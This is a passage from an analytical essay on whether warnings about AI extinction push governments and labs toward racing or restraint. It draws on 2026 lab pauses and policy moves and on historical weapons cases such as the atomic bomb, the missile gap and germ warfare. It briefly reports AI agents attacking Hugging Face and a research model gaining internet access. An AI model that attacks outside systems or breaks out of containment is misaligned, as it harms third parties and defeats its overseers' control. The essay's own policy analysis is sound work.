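Anthropic did lose government business when it refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut back its use of the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI had announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The deal illustrates the concern that a less careful rival will step in when a company holds back, although OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. The refusal also sent Anthropic's app to the top of Apple's download charts, so the net effect on its business is unclear, and the dispute was about misuse of AI rather than extinction.

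OpenAI has paused some of its work more than once. Altman said in July 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A research model then gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

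These pauses are better evidence than an essay, because a leading laboratory's computers are expensive to leave idle and its rivals were not bound to wait. But each followed a containment failure, which any company would want to fix before its software attacked somebody else, and the later pause lasted twelve days. OpenAI resumed once it had cut off live internet access and tightened its controls. So the company will stop when its own systems have visibly gone wrong. Nobody yet knows whether it would stop for a year because of a danger that hadn't yet appeared.

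The pauses also count against the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI paused for short periods without waiting for Anthropic, Google or China. The risk that a less careful rival will get ahead is some reason to avoid a long unilateral halt, but very little reason to avoid a two-week pause.

Pachocki's essay suggested a network of outside auditors as one way to enforce safety standards on everyone, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The accusation could be true despite Pachocki's suggestion, because chief scientists and lobbyists have different jobs and may not consult each other. Legislators would do better to judge OpenAI by what its lobbyists ask for, because that is what the company uses its influence to get.

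The strongest evidence of sincerity so far comes from individuals. Coxon gave up his shares, which makes it hard to argue that talk of extinction inside these companies is meant only to impress investors. His example is much weaker evidence about the executives who stayed. They could show their own sincerity by backing binding rules that would make them lose their lead, by restoring an unconditional promise to delay, or by meeting Karpf's test of postponing the stock market listing.

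### Campaigners with nothing to sell

These arguments about Anthropic and OpenAI don't carry over to everyone who says that AI might kill everyone, though critics sometimes extend them that way. The worry that a less careful rival will build AI first explains why someone who fears it would build it, but Yudkowsky and Soares aren't building it. They think the outcome would be the same whether the builder was careful or careless. Amodei disagrees with them about this, which is why he thinks such people are unserious.

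The theory that extinction warnings are a sales pitch also requires something to sell. MIRI's need for donations may tempt it to exaggerate, but Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down the companies whose shares the warning is supposed to sell. An investor who believed them would be in the bottom row of the table, holding a stake worth almost nothing.

Campaigners have no AI development to pause, so critics can test them only by checking whether they have a stake in building AI. Tallinn fails that test because he has invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, and critics are entitled to treat him as they treat the executives.

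Vinsel's original complaint can still apply to campaigners, because it covers critics who have no technology of their own to sell. He objected that academics won grants, and other critics won attention, for work that accepted the hype uncritically. If a campaigner trusts a company's forecasts and repeats them to millions of people, calling them "terrifying", the company may benefit. Whether it does depends on the audience and on how much of the message is about the machine's powers. A campaigner who focuses more on the companies' admissions, such as Hubinger's that Anthropic has no plan, does not help the share price.

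## What happened when people warned about earlier weapons?

AI companies have been warning about advanced AI while building it for only about a decade, so nobody knows yet what their warnings will lead to. With earlier weapons, historians can compare what people asked for with what governments did. The best-known case is the atomic bomb.

### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. By the summer of 1939, physicists in France and America were close to producing a chain reaction, and Szilard, by then a refugee in the United States, feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. He and two other refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt.

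Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, called a chain reaction almost certain and a bomb conceivable, though "much less certain". He wrote that one such bomb exploded on a boat might destroy a whole port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep government departments informed, secure a supply of uranium ore and speed up the experiments, with money from private donors if necessary. He ended by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

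Einstein plainly told Roosevelt that a rival might be ahead and that America should hurry. His request concerned uranium ore and laboratory budgets, so Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, overstates it by summarising the letter as a call for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. But Einstein did not ask anybody to refrain from building the bomb, so the letter is a poor precedent for the claim that a call to stop starts a race.

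Einstein's letter warning Roosevelt about atomic bombs took effect slowly. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered it in October 1939, and the government spent very little on atomic research for the next two years. Roosevelt approved a serious programme in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was practical. At its peak, the project took 0.4% of America's national income.

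Germany had no comparable project. Belfield writes that Hitler decided against one in June 1942, for three reasons. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. And the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Scientists in Chicago still believed they were racing Hitler when they produced the first chain reaction six months later.

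Belfield thinks the scientists' fear brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because governments would have struggled to justify the expense in peacetime. The Soviet Union needed only four years after the war to catch up, thanks to its spies in the American project. The decade is a guess, but if it is roughly right, then without that fear the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when an agreement to control it might have been easier to reach.

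One reader of Belfield's essay objected that this is hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb, and the reader thought the scientists had made the right decision given what they knew. Belfield largely agrees. What the scientists did once the facts were available is harder to defend. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter, and resigned. He was the only scientist to do so, and the threat of deportation kept him from telling the others why. Einstein later said he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

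### When the scientists asked for restraint

In June 1945, after Germany's defeat, a committee of project scientists in Chicago wrote to the Secretary of War. Its chairman was the physicist James Franck, and Szilard was a member. The Franck Report urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to other nations in an uninhabited place before considering its use on Japan. The committee expected America's monopoly to last only a few years. It argued that a surprise attack would ruin the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race.

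Days later, a panel of senior scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi told the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman, who never received it. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Bertrand Russell made a broader appeal in July 1955. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Einstein had signed shortly before his death, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. The signatories thought an agreement to give up nuclear weapons would be useful but not enough, because both sides would make them again as soon as war broke out.

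The United States and the Soviet Union kept enlarging their arsenals for three decades after the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955. They were already racing when it appeared, so they can hardly have got the idea from it. The Manifesto did lead to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides met to discuss arms control. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat.

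Nobody seems to have taken either appeal as encouragement. Officials understood the Franck Report and rejected its advice. Einstein had far more influence when he asked Roosevelt to get something than when he asked governments to give something up. This difference in influence should worry campaigners for a halt more than the risk of being misread.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, well-informed Americans again thought they were losing a race. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November the Gaither Report, which outside experts had prepared for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". Air Force and CIA analysts predicted that the Soviets might have several hundred of these missiles as early as 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

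Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at RAND. As a schoolboy he had written an essay against nuclear weapons. Belfield retells Ellsberg's account of working 70-hour weeks on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack, among brilliant colleagues who believed they were saving the world. Ellsberg didn't join RAND's generous pension scheme because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

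In 1961 a new intelligence estimate reported that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg concluded that he and his colleagues had been working "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem".

The new estimate didn't stop the American build-up. Officials had classified it above top secret, so few people learned that the gap was imaginary. The government had also sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy earlier. Belfield thinks the scare brought the large-scale deployment of these missiles forward by about five years.

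This warning did cause a race, but the people who gave it wanted more American missiles. Their estimate of q, the chance in the earlier model that the rival builds, was far too high. In 2022 Belfield feared that people who worry about AI would one day make the same mistake by convincing themselves that a careless opponent was ahead, and would then campaign for a sprint to AGI.

Another reader complained that Belfield had focused on races against imagined leads and hardly mentioned the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. American analysts, for example, had expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and made no claim about which mistake is more common. So the missile gap is a reason to check whether a rival is really racing, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the rival is to be bluffing.

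### Attention hazards

If warnings against a weapon can attract people to it, they are most likely to attract those who hadn't thought much about it before. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this an attention hazard, the risk created by drawing attention to a particularly potent idea, even one that is already "known". Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and finding the most effective one takes work. A country that publicly discusses which attack it fears most makes that search easier for its enemies.

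A new idea creates a different risk, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Szilard kept quiet about the chain reaction for six years because few others had thought of it. By 1939 physicists were publishing about it, so he could achieve much less by keeping quiet.

Silence can also attract attention. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

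### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

Critics who think a ban can advertise a weapon have a well-known example in Shiro Ishii, the Japanese army doctor who led the biological weapons programme known as Unit 731. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review by historians and microbiologists, Ishii read the Japanese delegation's report on the Protocol and reasoned that nobody would have prohibited such weapons unless they had significant potential.

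The evidence for this story is weaker than its popularity suggests. The review states it as fact, but in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, Tsuneishi (2005), a leading specialist on the subject, writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol convinced Ishii. Neither source quotes a document from the time in which Ishii gives this reason. The story is believable, since he was promoting biological weapons soon after 1925, but people may have embellished it as they retold it.

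Even if it is true, the Protocol was only one of several influences. Ishii spent two years visiting research centres in Europe and America and came back arguing that Japan would fall behind other countries. His laboratory opened in 1932, seven years after the Protocol, with the support of senior officers. Japan's conquest of Manchuria then gave him a secluded place to experiment on prisoners. An ambitious army bacteriologist might well have proposed the same programme after the same tour, even if there had been no treaty.

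Other governments started programmes for other reasons. The Soviet Union began organised research in 1925. Britain began in 1936 because of intelligence reports about German work, but Germany never made biological weapons a priority, so this was another case of a country racing to catch a rival that wasn't ahead.

The Protocol was also a weak ban. It didn't forbid developing, making or stockpiling the weapons, and in practice it only barred its members from using them first. Japan signed it but did not ratify it until 1970. Ishii could therefore conclude that other governments feared these weapons and that Japan was free to develop them. The kind of treaty that campaigners want for superintelligence would forbid building it. Still, the Protocol's long-term influence was probably good. Zanders (2025) argues in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it made these methods of war illegitimate and so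 laid the foundation for the later treaties that prohibited the weapons altogether.

If Ishii did infer from the ban that biological weapons worked well, he was largely wrong. His staff killed an estimated 3,000 prisoners at their main site near Harbin, and Japan's germ attacks across Asia sickened or killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, most of them civilians. But the army found the germs disappointing as weapons. In October 1940, bombers dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo. The epidemic killed 106 people before a quarantine contained it, and Tsuneishi counts the raid as a military failure. A few months later, Ishii admitted to his superior that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought".

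In 1942 Japanese troops in Zhejiang province overran an area that their own side had contaminated, mainly with cholera. A captured Japanese medic told the Americans that more than 10,000 of the troops fell ill and more than 1,700 died. The army's general staff lost confidence in biological weapons, but the programme continued and now aimed to put infected fleas in bombs that would be safer for Japanese troops.

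### Al-Qaeda and the bag of sugar

In the al-Qaeda case, a document does survive. In 2001 a journalist in Kabul bought two computers that had reportedly come from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief. They contained a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's closest associate. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes his remark about biological weapons: "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He wrote that the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them from easily available materials.

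Zawahiri didn't say whose concerns he meant. One suggestion is that he meant William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Investigators allegedly also found a photograph of the appearance in Afghanistan. Bostrom would call the bag of sugar an evocation hazard, a danger that comes from presenting something vividly rather than in dry prose.

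Former CIA director George Tenet instead traces al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's release of nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) reports that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. According to another Combating Terrorism Center article, the group "escalated" its chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996, which implies that the work had already begun. Zawahiri was also a trained surgeon, so he must have known that germs can kill.

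Zawahiri's message is still good evidence for a narrower claim. Public alarm probably moved biological weapons up al-Qaeda's list, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Zawahiri was impressed partly by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. Like Altman's 2015 email, his message is a private explanation from the time, by someone with no obvious reason to invent it.

These weapons were hard to make. Al-Qaeda started its programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The Pakistani microbiologist it recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him the following year. His successor was still at work when the American-led invasion ended the effort in late 2001. An American commission later judged that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies had thought, but al-Qaeda never carried out an anthrax attack.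 So officials who exaggerated how easy the weapons were to make may have both aroused the group's interest and misled it.

The anthrax Cohen warned about attracted Zawahiri because it was deadly and he wanted to kill large numbers of people. But a company or government that hears that superintelligence will kill everyone has a reason not to build it, unless it ignores that part of the warning or doesn't believe it.

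### Governments that gave up germ weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention goes much further than the 1925 Protocol, forbidding states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. If bans make weapons more attractive, interest should have grown after the convention took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union seems at first to support this idea. According to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), outsiders discovered between 1989 and 1992 that the Soviets had been violating the convention from the start with a massive secret programme.

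But the Soviets had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, so the convention did not create their interest. Belfield says they cheated at least partly because they thought America was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat too. The convention did not provide for inspections that might have corrected these beliefs. Belfield adds that by then the programme employed many people with a stake in keeping it going and enough influence to do so.

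President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The biologist Matthew Meselson had warned the administration that these were cheap weapons of mass killing, which would mostly help countries weaker than America. Bostrom makes a similar point about military research, that a country already far ahead may be safer if it doesn't hurry to invent the next weapon. Britain had said in 1959 that it was ending its offensive research, and South Africa later ended its programme too.

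American officials estimated that ten countries had offensive biological weapons programmes in 1989 and thirteen in 2001, but then removed several countries from the list. Bain and Cirincione (2006) report that there were fewer state programmes in 2006 than 15 years earlier, and that no state was known to have helped terrorists get biological weapons. These estimates depend on intelligence about secret work, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but they are evidence against the idea that a ban made the weapons irresistible.

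### Weapons that obey their builders

| Warning | What it asked for | Who heard it | Could the builder control the weapon? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | No use of gas or germs in war | Governments and armies | Germs only poorly | Ishii may have taken it as a hint; later treaties went further |
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Uranium and faster research | Roosevelt | Yes | A bomb project two years later |
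| Franck Report, 1945 | A demonstration first, then international control | War Department | Yes | The government used the bomb on Japan |
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Governments and the public | Yes, but not how a nuclear war would end | The arms race continued |
| Gaither Report, 1957 | A stronger missile force | Eisenhower | Yes | A race against four Soviet missiles |
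| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No germ weapons at all | Governments | Only poorly | Many complied; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Cohen's broadcast, 1997 | Attention to the danger of anthrax | Television viewers, perhaps al-Qaeda | Al-Qaeda never had a working weapon | A small programme that failed |

Nuclear weapons don't choose their own targets. Roosevelt could reasonably expect the United States to control any bomb it built, so the fear of a German bomb was a reason to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a government could expect to control a superintelligence. If Einstein had written to Roosevelt that the first bomb would probably destroy the whole world as soon as anyone assembled it, Roosevelt would have had a strong reason to keep uranium from Germany but no reason to want any himself.

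Heisenberg's worry about the atmosphere came close to this. If Belfield is right that it influenced the decision, then even Hitler's government treated the risk of losing control as a reason not to build the bomb, although the practical obstacles would probably have been enough on their own. American physicists had the same worry, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate before the first test that the atmosphere could not catch fire, and they went ahead. AI developers can't yet make a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

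Germ weapons are a closer comparison, because they could infect the side that used them. The Japanese army lost 1,700 men in the Zhejiang disaster but didn't give up germ weapons, because it survived the loss and could look for a safer design. AI companies may likewise treat accidents with weaker systems as faults to repair. Usually they will be right, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try with a superintelligence.

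Governments could also give up germ weapons without losing much. The weapons were unreliable, nobody made money from them, and the United States kept its nuclear arsenal. AI systems earn their makers billions and are useful long before they become dangerous, so a government that gives up the most advanced ones must be far more convinced by the warning than Nixon had to be by Meselson's. AI may be easier to inspect, though, because large data centres are harder to hide than germ warfare research, which can be concealed among ordinary medical laboratories.

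## Do warnings make governments race or restrain?

President Nixon gave up germ weapons, which did little to weaken American power. Landau-Taylor doubts that the American government would treat AI the same way. In January 2025 he predicted that if campaigners convinced the government that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, it would "drive research and development for military purposes" rather than regulate AI to a halt. He wrote that the government had pursued military development of every powerful new technology for a hundred years.

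He thinks the research would simply move from companies to the government, and mostly the same people would do it. He expects some of Yudkowsky's followers to take jobs in military laboratories working towards AGI.

The forecast depends on officials coming to believe both that AI is supremely powerful and that companies can't be trusted with it. Officials who believe only that AI is powerful have a reason to help the companies go faster. They would have the government take over the work only if they also distrusted the companies.

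Landau-Taylor's appeal to history is weaker than it sounds. The United States developed germ weapons, as he would expect, but later destroyed them. Officials may well want a powerful technology when they first hear of it and change their minds later. Yudkowsky and Soares would find little reassurance in this, because they think a government that builds superintelligence first won't get the chance to reconsider.

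### What governments have done

| Action | Legal status in early December 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on selling advanced chips to China, from October 2022 | Binding regulations | China's military and technological progress |
| A congressional commission's proposal for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project, November 2024 | Advice to Congress | Rivalry with China |
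| President Trump's pledge to win the AI race, July 2025 | Political promise | American dominance and economic growth |
| White House accord with AI companies, September 2026 | Voluntary | Recent AI safety failures |
| Three bills on frontier AI in Congress, December 2026 | None is law | Dangerous models and AI that improves itself |
| Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for humans to keep control of AI, November 2026 | Policy statement | Loss of control |
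| UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a global framework, November 2026 | Request to member states | Growing risks and too little oversight |

The first three actions favour racing. The American government began restricting chip exports about five months before the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter, so no famous call for a halt can have prompted the restrictions. Officials wanted to hold back China's armed forces and technology industry, and would have wanted this even if nobody had predicted human extinction.

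A warning could still make such controls harsher. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) thought the Biden administration had so far carefully weighed the benefits of restricting chips against the risk of worsening a great-power conflict. He feared that belief in an imminent superintelligence "could tilt the scales" towards more extreme measures. His claim is more modest than Landau-Taylor's and easier to believe, because a chip that might help decide who dominates the world matters far more than one that improves a missile.

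Some people who fear extinction from AI have asked for strict chip controls. Landau-Taylor notes that some of them want the controls in order to keep the West ahead of China, while others want a treaty with China. Those who defend the controls as a way to stay ahead are supporting a race, whatever they think of superintelligence.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project to race to AGI. This proposal is the closest match to the forecast, though it came two months before Landau-Taylor published his article. The commission's members clearly believed that AGI would be enormously important. They may have got that idea from people who fear AI, but it could equally have come from the AI companies or from Aschenbrenner, who published his case for racing that June.

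The commission gave competition with China as its reason, unsurprisingly for a body Congress created to study China. Its members almost certainly didn't expect AGI to kill everyone. The episode therefore suggests that officials can adopt the claim that AGI would be powerful without the claim that it would be dangerous, and Landau-Taylor is right to worry about that.

### Trump's "Super Intelligence"

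Trump seems to have picked up the same half of the message. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly treats American dominance of AI as central to his legacy. On 29 September 2026 he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

That day he also signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in official usage with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of a new era. Basu reports that Trump also asked Congress to write the new name into law. The order governs only the terms that federal agencies use. Campaigners use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that they think nobody should build, but the official term now covers the software behind a government website that Trump had launched that morning.

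Trump would probably have wanted to win the race even without any warnings, since national prestige and economic growth are reason enough. But he trusts the companies, so he has not done what Landau-Taylor predicted. In late 2026 private firms were still developing the leading American models, and he was praising the firms for "tremendous self-policing".

The American military is expanding its use of AI. In the same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the Pentagon's drone programmes. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council in November that today's wars had become "proving grounds" for AI that helps to choose targets. Armies want these systems because drones and faster targeting are useful now. Their interest fits Landau-Taylor's forecast, but we would expect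 the same interest if campaigners had kept quiet.

### Washington after the autumn warnings

September 2026 is a better test because legislators heard several prominent warnings in quick succession. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, and Amodei asked for a slowdown on 12 September.

Senators from both parties have backed AI proposals that do not call for building advanced AI faster. Three days after Amodei's essay, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. According to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders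 wanted to ban superintelligence.

The alarm had produced many proposals for restraint but no laws. Stanciuc reports that senators did not expect any of the proposals to advance. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee in the House over the summer had reached the floor.

The White House acted faster but asked for less. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump, promising "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating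 them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. If that is right, accidents did at least as much as arguments to bring it about. Their effects are hard to separate, because people who had already heard predictions of loss of control were likely to see the attack on Hugging Face as more than an ordinary software fault.

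Trump went further in early October, when he announced a Super Intelligence Force that includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Director of National Intelligence leads it, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the force had given developers of frontier models until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. It also describes the administration as already requiring, in effect, that companies get approval before they release advanced models.

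About two months after promising not to stifle AI, the president was checking it quite closely. The checks don't stop anyone from training more powerful systems, and they may last only as long as the White House cares about them, but they are very different from a military crash programme.

Landau-Taylor could answer that Trump has put the country's intelligence chief in charge. O'Shaughnessy warned in 2023 that fear of superintelligence would move decisions about AI into security bodies, which tend to focus on great-power competition and leave out civil rights groups and poorer countries. That seems to be happening in Washington. An official whose job is to keep America ahead of its rivals might examine a dangerous model and decide that the government should have one, though nothing on record shows that this has happened.

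### Three bills

Hashim and colleagues compare three detailed bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal approvals into a licensing system. Both rely on independent organisations to test the models.

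The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, although it is only a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

The draft would also let officials require a set level of human oversight and limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power and other resources go into them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. No other provision in the three bills comes as close to what campaigners for a halt want, and it would restrict American companies but not Chinese ones. Congress would be unlikely to consider it if it cared only about winning.

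The draft's greatest weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents. The draft also has only one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

### Britain and the United Nations

Andy Burnham's statement of 30 November 2026 is the clearest case of a warning that moved a head of government towards restraint. He told a committee of MPs that he had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and read out parts of it (transcribed in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute's staff wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster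 than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham added that he had talked to leading people at AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some of them thought "intervention is needed". He had spoken to Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days before. So executives building the technology warned a prime minister about it, and he responded by asking for international limits.

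An earlier warning helped make this one possible. O'Shaughnessy recalls that in 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of AI companies and then spoke about the threat of "superintelligent" AI. Burnham credits Sunak with setting up the institute. Sunak's government took the danger seriously and created the institute to examine other people's models, and three years later its staff alerted another prime minister.

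Burnham did not ask for a halt. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

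Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree on a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during Britain's presidency in 2027. For now it is a plan for negotiations. The bill he promised to pass at home concerns cyber security and wouldn't limit how powerful AI systems become.

Britain gives up less by holding back than America would. The British government has no superintelligence project to abandon, and it has little to gain from joining a race it is unlikely to win. Burnham's reaction is therefore better evidence that officials can understand a warning than that a leading power would act on it.

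Guterres has even less to lose, and he cannot make law. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His reason, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), was that the risks were becoming clearer as AI grew more powerful and spread. The next day he told the Security Council that combining AI with the systems that control nuclear weapons would be "a recipe for catastrophe". He also complained that AI was spreading falsehoods and that its makers were not accountable.

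The response at the Barbados summit was also mixed. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. After two days of warnings about AI, the governments taking part wanted frontier AI to stay under human control, but they also asked for regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries could have basic computing power. These requests are compatible, because such pools would be far too small for a race to superintelligence.

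Landau-Taylor has so far been right that governments do not respond to warnings by halting AI, but mostly wrong about what they do instead. After the warnings of autumn 2026, governments proposed tests, audits, licences and negotiations, while the people who wanted to race mostly cited China or economic growth, as they had before. The most common result has been a compromise in which the companies keep developing AI and someone checks their work. His forecast could still come true if a future American government decides the companies are too careless to be left in charge and takes over their laboratories instead of closing them.

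Governments also hear from people who aren't frightened. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). An official who hears both sides and decides to race may have believed the executives and ignored the campaigners.

### What surveys could show

Voters' reactions also matter, since politicians will need their support either to race or to slow down. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll for their publication, Transformer, which found that American voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. That is some evidence against the view that talk of superintelligence makes the public demand a race. But a single poll can't show why people want a slowdown, and many of them may be thinking about jobs or electricity bills.

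A survey experiment would be a better test. Researchers would randomly assign people to read that superintelligence might kill everyone, that China might build it first, both claims, or neither. Everyone would then choose between a faster national programme, an agreement with China to stop, and no change.

The most important group would be the people who read both the extinction warning and the message about China, because governments hear both. They should support a national programme more than people who read only about China if critics are right, and less if the warning works as campaigners hope. The researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Even a large experiment would measure only first impressions, whereas a president gets months of briefings.

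### Plain speech, smaller harms or silence

People who fear superintelligence can say plainly that it may kill everyone, campaign on smaller harms that worry more people, or keep quiet to avoid making others want to build it.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Soares explains why he and Yudkowsky favor speaking plainly. They think people are good at spotting dishonesty. Someone who campaigns on a problem they privately consider secondary will tend to argue badly, and listeners will conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. Remedies for the smaller problems also wouldn't solve the large one, since a law against deepfakes doesn't stop a company from building superintelligence. And there may not be enough time to persuade the public gradually.

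They also think indirectness is unnecessary, because officials respond better to frankness. Soares recalls a dinner where people concerned about AI brought up terrorists who might use it. An elected official replied that his own fears were much worse. He feared that AI that improved itself could exist within three years and might wipe everyone out.

The story shows that an official can take extinction seriously, but not whether he would then want a treaty or a crash programme. The endorsements that Soares quotes for the book are slightly better evidence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI would lead to extinction but thought the book's proposals for "global guardrails" deserved serious consideration. Fiona Hill, formerly of the National Security Council, called the book a plea to "step back from the brink". If Landau-Taylor's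 theory were right, people with these careers would have asked for a military programme. But publishers choose endorsements from readers who liked the book, and both Shanahan and Hill had already left government.

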